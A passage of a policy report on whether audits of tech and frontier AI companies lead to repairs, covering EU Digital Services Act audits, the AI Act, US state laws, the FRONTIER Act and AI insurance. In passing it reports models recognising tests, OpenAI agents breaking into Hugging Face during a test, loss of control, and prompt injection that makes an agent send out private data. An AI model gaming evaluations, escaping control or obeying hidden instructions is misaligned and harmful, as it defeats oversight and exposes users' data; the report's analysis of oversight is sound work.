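3. Within one month of receiving the recommendations, the company adopts an "audit implementation report". It must describe how it will carry them out. Where it refuses, it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures it has taken.
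4. The company sends both reports to the European Commission and its national regulator, and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit.
5. A year later, an auditor examines the company again.

A company may therefore refuse a recommendation, as the US Secretary of Transportation may refuse one from the accident investigators, but it must respond. A negative opinion carries no fine in itself, but the Commission can open its own investigation, and fines can reach 6% of annual global turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. If the Commission finds that a company has breached the duties reserved for the largest services, Article 75 of the Act requires an action plan that includes an independent audit of the repair. This makes the fifth level of uptake a legal requirement, but only for companies found in breach.

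Most services fail their Digital Services Act audits overall. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts negative results for 18 of 19 services in the first year, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts them for 19 of 23 in the second. But the services passed on most individual duties. The share of duties with negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%, and some duties changed far more than others.

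| Duty | Negative opinions, first year | Negative opinions, second year |
|---|---|---|
| All duties | 11% | 6% |
| Avoid manipulative page design | About 26% | 5% |
| Offer recommendations not based on profiling | 22% | 0% |
| Process reports of illegal content properly | 36% | 14% |
| Tell people promptly what was decided about their reports | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from approved organisations | 0% | 23% |

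The falls are what one would expect if companies were repairing the faults auditors named. For recommendation systems, KPMG found that about half the services moved from a negative opinion to "positive with comments". Some documents show repairs directly. In the 2025 audit of the Play app store, published by Google (2025), the auditor went back to failures and listed separately those that Google had already remedied, either during the audit period or under its implementation report.

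Other explanations could account for part of the improvement. Four of the services audited in the second year had no audit in the first. Companies also get better at showing compliance, and better records can turn a negative opinion into a positive one without users noticing any difference. KPMG sells these audits, so it has some reason to present them as useful, but it also notes little evidence that corrections to the handling of illegal content last. The rises in the table are hard to explain if companies were steadily fixing problems, unless auditors had become stricter or better at testing those duties.

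There appears to be no public total of the audit recommendations companies have accepted and refused, though their implementation reports contain the information needed to compile one. Google's report on the year to May 2025 covers 352 duties across five services. It sets out the measures the company has taken or will take and its reasons for not carrying out certain recommendations. X (2025) answered its audit report of 1 September 2025 in the same month, as the deadline requires. KPMG's headline figures count auditors' opinions on whether companies met each duty, so they don't show what the companies agreed to do. A total compiled from the implementation reports would be far more complete than anything available for frontier AI.

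### Where companies, auditors and the Commission diverge

Many of the duties are vague enough for reasonable people to disagree. One auditor gave a service a negative opinion for its time-limited offers and "infinite scroll", a feed that keeps loading as the user moves down. The auditor considered these manipulative, but a company could call them ordinary design. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that some companies disclosed compliance benchmarks that they had defined themselves. An audit against such a benchmark can show only whether a company met its own standard.

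Auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram in the second year because the Commission had so many investigations open. For the same reason, auditors reached no conclusion on whether several social media companies had assessed and reduced the wider risks of their services. The audits are therefore least informative about the companies that worry the regulator most, although it may be sensible for an auditor to avoid contradicting a regulator in the middle of a case.

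The audit of X differed sharply from the European Commission's findings. The auditor gave a positive opinion on every individual duty, in some cases with comments, but a negative opinion overall because of the Commission's investigations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X over its public archive of advertisements, which lacked essential data and was hard to access. The audit and the fine may have concerned different periods, so the auditor was not necessarily wrong, but anyone relying on the results for individual duties would not have expected the fine.

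Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first year but the highest share of any service in the second. Part of this change comes from how the opinions were counted, because Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each verdict to every duty within the article. A change in opinions can therefore reflect how the auditor worked as much as what the company did.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its turnover, which is a large threat, but companies can see that it has used this power only once. By KPMG's count, it had sent 58 formal requests for information, which led to 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had ended by the time of the study, two with binding commitments and one with the fine on X. The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not even published an audit report by December 2025.

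### ChatGPT comes under the Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, bringing an AI chatbot under these rules. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 designated services and says the newest must comply by January 2027.

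OpenAI will therefore have to hire an auditor and respond publicly to the auditor's recommendations. The first platforms published their audits about 15 months after their duties began. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in the spring of 2028.

The audit will also miss much of what frontier evaluators look for. It covers the service that people in the EU use, including illegal content, the protection of minors and wider risks to society. It does not cover models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the EU AI Act deals separately with the models themselves. It is unsettled how the Commission will apply rules written for search engines to a chatbot, though Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect supervision over the coming months to resolve many of the open questions. Even so, a duty to give reasons for every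 recommendation it rejects would be new for OpenAI, which publicly explained only some of its rejections over gpt-oss.

### Which features went with repair

| | New York | Meta settlement | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a bad result, the company must | Publish it | Meet the target or face the court | Accept each recommendation or justify refusing |
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer | Meta, with the government's consent | The platform |
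| Largest penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | Whatever the court orders | 6% of global turnover |
| Evidence of repair | One employer avoided such tools in the city | Housing ads became more balanced | Fewer negative opinions on most duties |
| Who checked the repair | Nobody, as a rule | Guidehouse, and researchers with their own ads | The next year's auditor |

It is easiest to see whether companies fixed the problems an audit found where someone had to measure again. Meta knew that Guidehouse would recalculate its results every four months, and European platforms know that an auditor will be back within a year. New York's employers also need a new audit each year, but nobody compares it with the last one to see whether the tool improved.

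Requiring a result also helped. Meta had to deliver ads within set limits, while New York's employers only had to produce a document. Meta could also fix the software at fault because it controlled it, which most employers in New York did not. The size of the fine seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since Meta's was trivial and the company still made the clearest repair of the three.

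In all three regimes the audited company picks its auditor. The same arrangement produced false reports in Gujarat. It did not stop Meta from making repairs, perhaps because the targets left Guidehouse little room for judgement and outsiders could test the result. The arrangement may do more damage in Europe, where much depends on the auditor's opinion.

Three cases can't show which of these features caused the repairs, because the regimes differ in almost every way. In New York, a city department with few resources faced employers of every kind, while federal prosecutors faced one rich company and the Commission faced a couple of dozen. The threat of a trial alone might have made Meta correct its housing ads, even without numerical targets. European platforms might have improved in their second year under any system that made them examine their practices closely. Only the comparison between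 Meta's housing ads and its job or credit ads holds the company constant, and it rests on a single advertisement.

It is also unclear how well a target like Meta's would work for frontier AI. Regulators could set one for housing ads because the people who see an ad can be counted, and even that target didn't measure how many people the ads reached. A developer told to reduce how often its model attacks outsiders in simulated tests could meet the target with a model that had learned to recognise the tests.

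## Laws for frontier developers and what they require after a finding

The Digital Services Act applies to OpenAI through its ChatGPT service, while other laws regulate frontier model developers directly. How much these laws help an evaluator depends on whether an outsider must examine the company, whether the company must respond to the findings, and who can enforce either requirement. The table compares the European Union's AI Act, two American state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026.

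| Law or bill | Must an outsider examine the company? | Must it answer the findings? | Who can compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Yes, if it signed the code, with exceptions | Not point by point | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Yes, every year | No | US and participating state attorneys general |
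| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Yes, continuously | Yes, within 14 days | The same, and the Secretary of Commerce in an emergency |

### Europe: the power to demand a repair

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, run adversarial tests on it and reduce its risks, but the developer may do all the testing itself. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which a company can sign as a way to show that it complies with the Act, adds the requirement for outside testers.

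Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed, or they looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The first exception spares companies from repeating tests after every small update. The second is easier to abuse, because a company that offers poor terms may get no suitable applicants.

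Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including any available reports from the outside evaluators. They don't have to respond to each of the evaluators' recommendations. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. If that evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict or recall a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

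A private evaluator's finding doesn't by itself trigger a demand for a repair, because the Commission must first decide to look into it. Even so, the government institutes that test models in Britain and the United States have no comparable power to demand repairs.

### California and New York: keeping one's own promises

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

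An outside finding has legal force in California mainly when it shows that a company did not follow its own framework or misdescribed what it had done. SB 53 gives the attorney general few grounds to act on a finding that the framework itself is too weak.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like California's law, it does not require an outside check. A bill in the state Assembly would require developers to engage a "third party verifier" to confirm that they follow their own frameworks. The verifier could not be an affiliate of the developer.

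Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks before either state required one, so it is hard to credit these laws with those frameworks. The laws mainly make it riskier for a company to ignore a framework it has published.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. The revenue and spending figures cover three years and include affiliates. Companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

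| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework; undergo a yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Retain a licensed verifier |

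A company must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, which requires no audit. This may sensibly spare young companies, but a developer that keeps its best model for internal research could be dangerous long before it has customers. The emergency powers described below would still apply to such a developer.

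### The yearly audit

The bill would require large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own framework, which is the compliance review that Homewood and colleagues proposed. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count.

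The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but the developer could forbid note-taking or insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor may recommend improvements, and the developer doesn't have to reply. However, the bill legally requires the developer to follow its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If the auditor reports that the developer skipped a test it promised in its framework, the report could be evidence in a lawsuit, which gives the developer a strong reason to run the test.

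The developer could also delete the promise from its framework. After a major change like this, it need only publish a justification within 30 days, provided that the new version meets minimum requirements. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write those requirements within 180 days of the law's enactment. If they are weak, companies that promise little will do better in audits.

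### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

For very large developers, the bill would also require a judgement on whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The Under Secretary would license "independent verification organizations", and each very large developer would have to retain one. An earlier draft, published in June as the Great American AI Act, would have had the director of CAISI license them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

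The verifier asks whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, a model must have helped to make a weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

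This standard leaves a lot of room for disagreement. If one verifier puts the yearly chance that a model causes a million deaths at one in 10,000 and another puts it at one in 100, the first expects an average of 100 deaths a year and the second 10,000. Both estimates may be defensible, and the model's benefits could easily outweigh the first but not the second. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that lawmakers should first define what an audit measures and against which standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

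The verifier must report at least every six months. After each report, the bill sets a timetable:

1. The verifier sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same moment. It lists any weaknesses and the corrective actions needed.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do about those actions.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
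4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the main findings and the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a redacted version of the report.

The government receives the report at the same time as the company, so the company cannot request changes to the final text before an official has read it. OpenAI could request such changes when METR reviewed gpt-oss, as could Anthropic in METR's earlier reviews. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to check whether the developer carried out the corrective actions, which would be the fifth level of uptake.

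The developer must publish the verifier's report but need not publish its own reply or the verifier's opinion of that reply. The papers it sends to the Under Secretary are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Outsiders could therefore read that a verifier had recommended stronger monitoring and still not know whether the company agreed. Anyone repeating the Belfer Center's count of documented responses would have much the same problem as before.

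### Fathom's objection: nothing between a letter and an emergency

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, supports the bill but wants it to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, rather than only when a catastrophe is imminent.

Under the bill, a very large developer that fails to send its written reply can be fined up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. The bill lists no penalty for a developer that replies on time but leaves the fault in place. Unlike the Digital Services Act, it doesn't require the developer to give reasons for refusing to fix it.

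For example, METR has complained that Claude models may recognise tests. A verifier might report that this made the company's alignment tests unreliable and recommend better ones. The company could reply that it was studying the problem. The verifier could call that inadequate, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment, which would probably reach the same conclusion. Nobody could order the company to fix the tests unless the danger became imminent, and unreliable tests might not detect that.

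Two provisions might narrow the gap. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This could become a power to order repairs, but the phrase appears in a list of rules for verifiers, so a court might decide it applies only to them. The Under Secretary could also try to require every framework to include a promise to carry out the verifier's recommendations, which would make breaking that promise a violation. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the bill's Democratic co-author, describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", which suggests that developers would challenge such a rule.

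A decent argument against making every recommendation binding is that verifiers have an incentive to recommend too much. A verifier loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had reported the weakness, recommended an adequate fix and can blame the developer for not making it. This gives it a good incentive to report bad news, which the auditors in Gujarat lacked. But an unnecessary recommendation does the verifier little harm, while a missing one could end its business. An official who could order a repair after hearing both sides would deal with that problem better than a rule that made every recommendation binding. The European Commission already has roughly this power.

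### Emergency orders

A verifier that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against frontier developers of any size.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and can end sooner if the developer asks for a hearing. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

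An order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. Once the developer meets the conditions, the Secretary must lift the order. The company's permission to operate therefore depends on the repair, which is the strongest form of standing in any of these laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes the bill as a "visibility bill" with strong enforcement powers.

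The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government again used export controls against a model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, a court might have to decide whether the restriction was really about catastrophic risk and therefore invalid. The bill would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would also remove a tool officials could use before a risk became imminent.

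### Who could qualify as a verifier

To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. Few candidates have both the skill and the independence. Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic could rule it out, and METR would have to drop its rule against taking money from AI companies or find someone else to pay for the work.

A verifier may hire specialists for parts of the work, but the specialists must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. The bill largely protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct, which should make it easier for small organisations to enter the market. It also means that a careless verifier faces a greater risk from action by the Under Secretary than from lawsuits by victims.

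The drafters seem to have expected a shortage of verifiers. Developers would not need one until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room for a client, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether there are enough. The duty would never begin if no organisation qualified. If only one did, several developers would have to hire it within a year, and it could hardly examine them all properly.

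Developers would still choose their verifier. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said on the same panel as Schruers that his colleagues were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. The FRONTIER Act relies on the threat that a verifier could lose its licence. Whether that is enough depends on how willing an official would be to revoke the licence of a verifier used by several large companies.

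Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees the licensing system as the bill's main strength, because verifiers can update their methods without a new law. That is persuasive because AI changes so fast, but it also means that much of what the law requires would depend on rules nobody has written yet.

### Overriding the states

As introduced, the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the bill targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a related Illinois law on frontier safety, SB 315. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could also sue developers under the federal law.

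The ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, but large developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire their first auditor. For some of that year, a developer might be free to ignore a framework that California now requires it to follow.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would override only state laws that are less protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would then have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state law that required a yearly audit and made the company publish its reply would be stricter than the July bill on openness but more lenient on frequency.

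Schruers wants one national approach because conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small businesses. That argument is weaker for this bill than for AI law in general, since the bill's audits would apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state AI laws that conflict with them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

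### A rival approach: the off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would rely more on shutdowns than on audits. The Department of Homeland Security would require companies to remain able to shut down their systems. It could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

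Lieu and Moran introduced their AI kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems offered to others. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have covered it.

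The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered it. It counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a reportable incident and makes no exception for tests in that case. Its verifiers would also have to examine how the company uses its models internally.

A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators request developers' internal figures on how much AI contributes to building new models, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. METR could have used such figures when it had to judge Anthropic's claims about automated research from a survey of 16 employees. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. In November, Amodei also proposed mandatory audits and evaluators inside the companies.

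### Where the FRONTIER Act stood in December

The bill had six sponsors, three from each party, when it went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, a likely ally of the bill, responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the November changes. The changes include audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November, so it is not yet clear whether the new version would address Fathom's objection.

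If the House and Senate don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for binding rules on frontier models but calls the timing uncertain. On the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one to be signed by then.

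## Insurers

Insurers can act without waiting for Congress. They usually renew policies every year, so they could ask about new safety findings each time. But a company that dislikes an insurer's conditions can look for another insurer or go without cover.

### From a finding to a repair

Suppose an outside evaluator shows that a company's AI agent can be tricked into sending customer records to a stranger. The company's insurer could press for a repair in six ways.

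| What the insurer does | Why the company might repair the fault | What the insurer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about findings before offering cover | A false answer can void the policy | Which evaluations took place and everything they found |
| Requires a test or audit | The company gets no cover until it passes | Which version the testers examined, and what counts as a pass |
| Offers a lower premium | The repair earns a discount | How much the repair reduces likely claims |
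| Sets a deadline for the repair | Cover ends if the company misses it | Whether the repair works, ideally from a retest |
| Excludes that kind of harm | The company would have to pay those claims itself | How to tell which later claims the fault caused |
| Refuses to renew | Customers or lenders may insist on cover | Whether the fault is still there at renewal |

An insurer needs the most knowledge to offer a discount, because it has to estimate how many claims the repair will prevent. With a deadline, it only has to find out whether the company has fixed the problem. A deadline backed by a retest would also reach the fifth level of uptake, while asking questions alone may only produce an acknowledgement.

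*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in AI agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages to outsiders. An attacker can hide instructions in the content that make the agent send out the private data. Filters catch most known attacks, but the only certain defence is to remove one of the three abilities. An insurer could make that a condition of cover, which would suit this weakness better than a premium discount. The products that Leung and colleagues examined do not appear to set a price on this weakness.

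### What a repair is worth to the company

In an invented example, the company pays a premium of $1 million a year and the repair would cost $2 million.

| Insurer's response (all figures invented) | What the company gains by repairing | Time to recover $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% discount after the repair | $100,000 a year | 20 years |
| Premium 50% higher until the repair | $500,000 a year | 4 years |
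| Exclusion of claims from the fault, which has a 5% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss | $1 million a year on average | 2 years |
| Refusal to renew, when customers who require cover bring in $6 million of profit a year | $6 million a year | 4 months |

The discount would not pay for the repair within any period a business is likely to consider. It would not even pay for an audit, since the cheapest one Brundage and colleagues describe costs at least $300,000. Refusing coverage works far better because the company then risks losing its customers.

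Whether an insurer can make a company fix a fault depends on what other insurers do. If a rival offers the same cover for $1.3 million without asking any questions, the company can pay the extra $300,000 a year, leave the fault unrepaired and still keep its customers. The repair would then take almost seven years to pay for itself.

### Exclusions that no repair can lift

In 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from standard corporate liability policies, according to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article on AI insurance. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions but wanted the option to do so later.

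WR Berkley's exclusion is the broadest. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes this "absolute" exclusion, which applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". A company would lose the same cover whether it repaired every fault or none, so the exclusion gives it no reason to act on a particular finding.

When insurers exclude AI losses from cover, companies have to pay for those losses themselves. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues that this will push companies towards testing and clearer safety standards. That is plausible for a company that could not survive a large claim. Others may use less AI or simply accept the risk.

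Standard wording followed in January 2026. The Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that writes policy forms for much of the American industry, published three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
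- CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

An insurer that adopts the forms does not have to apply them to every customer. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from autumn 2026, lists AIG and Chubb among the insurers that could use the exclusions in future. AIG said it adopts the standard forms automatically. Verisk was considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

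Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to leave insurers that did so. Marsh acts for the companies that buy insurance, so its letter also shows how competition can weaken an insurer's demands.

The exclusions may do more for safety indirectly. Aon, another broker, estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now carry is "silent", meaning ordinary policies neither mention nor exclude it. An insurer that has not noticed a risk will not ask about safety findings. If exclusions end silent cover, companies that still want protection will have to buy it separately, often from insurers that test the system first.

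Leung and colleagues mapped how far this change had gone by June 2026. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations, claiming to offer cover in 53% of these and excluding it in 20%. The rest of the 461 were unclear. The map relies on public statements and marketing, so the policies themselves probably cover less.

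In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Allen (2026) blames insurers' retreat from AI on their inability to verify a company's controls. If Allen is right, insurers need auditors at least as much as auditors need them. Allen proposes four government measures, starting with a database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The database would help insurers estimate losses, but they would still have to check whether a particular company had repaired a given fault.

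### How much cover frontier developers have

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Insurance Journal (2025), another of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower, and all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims. No comparable figure for Anthropic appears to be public. Both companies were considering using investors' money to settle claims.

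Insurers that specialise in AI think the largest developers may face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that these companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover doesn't exist.

An insurer has little leverage over a developer if it covers only a small part of the developer's risk. If OpenAI has $300 million of cover and faces $10 billion in claims, it bears 97% of the risk itself. The premium is also small for a company of its size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the usual price of technology liability insurance at 0.3–3% of the maximum payout. At 3%, $300 million of cover would cost $9 million a year, and a 10% discount would save $900,000, which would hardly be enough to make OpenAI delay a major model.

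The policies also exclude many of the harms that frontier evaluators test for. Trout expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and notes that insurers typically exclude chemical and biological harm too. So if an evaluator shows that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the insurer would probably not have to pay for the resulting harm.

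However, a policy can benefit a developer in ways other than the money it would pay out. According to the Wall Street Journal, insurers sell special policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has assessed the risk. A developer preparing to sell shares might be embarrassed to explain why its insurer had refused to renew its policy.

Directors have a more personal interest. Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to protect executives and board members who are sued over their decisions. David Sacks, by then a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers could strengthen the September accord. In some circumstances, an insurer might refuse this cover because of a safety issue that staff had reported internally under the accord. Members of a board committee that ignored an auditor's report could then be risking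 their own money. The threat of losing cover could also lead a cautious company to put fewer problems in writing.

### Policies that require a test

A few insurers do examine an AI system before they cover it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, sells insurance for AI agents and publishes a standard for them called AIUC-1. LRQA, a certification firm, describes an AIUC-1 audit as a review of a company's policies, controls and technical safeguards, with thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. These repeated attacks could reveal that a repair has stopped working between renewals.

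ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, put its agents through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. It received a certificate that allowed it to obtain insurance for the voice agents its customers use. According to Leung and colleagues, AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover.

Other policies come through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors and insurers share unusual risks. Armilla, a specialist firm, launched its Lloyd's-backed policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. According to ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?*, Armilla tests models before offering cover but may turn down whole fields, such as medical diagnosis and mental health. A company in one of those fields might get no benefit from a good test result.

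Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German insurer, has sold a narrower product that covers suppliers of AI models if a model performs worse than the supplier promised its customers. The insurer and the supplier have to agree in advance on how to measure performance, as the US government and Meta did with housing ads. This works for a model that detects fraud or faulty parts, but nobody has agreed on a comparable measure of whether a general-purpose model is safe.

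There appears to be no public case of an insured company changing a system because it failed one of these tests. Some probably have, since a company that wants a certificate will usually fix what it fails and try again, but it has little reason to publicize the first result. The figure of 5,835 tests shows only how much testing took place. If AIUC published how many tests its customers failed at first and how many they still failed after making changes, outsiders could start to judge whether the demand for a certificate leads companies to fix their systems.

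LRQA names ElevenLabs, the customer-service company Intercom and the automation company UiPath as early users of AIUC-1. All three sell AI agents to businesses, and none is a frontier developer. ElevenLabs trains its own voice models, but a company that builds an agent on another company's model can fix only part of the system. It can add a filter, remove a tool or require a person to approve certain actions. If the fault is in the model itself, the insurer's demand affects the model's developer only if customers pass it on or switch to another supplier.

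AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, and it earns more when more companies pass. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis because the companies they rated paid them. If AIUC loses money when a certified agent fails, it has a better incentive than the agencies did. Leung and colleagues class AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that writes policies on behalf of other insurers, so the incentive's strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears itself.

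### Brundage's prediction

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, says insurance "moves fast" and expects insurers to demand audits of frontier developers even if governments do not. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, insurers that cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could require them to be audited. Insurers that cover other businesses against interruptions could require an independent evaluation of the AI models those businesses depend on.

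Demands from the insurers of businesses that use AI models look more promising. OpenAI can pay its own claims, but that does not help a bank whose insurer refuses to cover work done with an unaudited model. If enough insurers refused, OpenAI would need an audit to keep its customers.

Several of the people who argue for insurance have a stake in it, though that does not make the prediction wrong. AIUC helps fund Brundage's institute and would gain if audits became a normal condition of insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, discloses that Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, sits on METR's board and used to be METR's chief operating officer.

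The main case against relying on insurers comes from Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), who argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that insurers have too little information to reward safer companies. Companies have strong reasons to hide incidents, and records of past incidents soon lose their value because the technology changes quickly. Insurers also don't know which safeguards work best. An audit could show that a company had a certain safeguard but not how many claims the safeguard would prevent.

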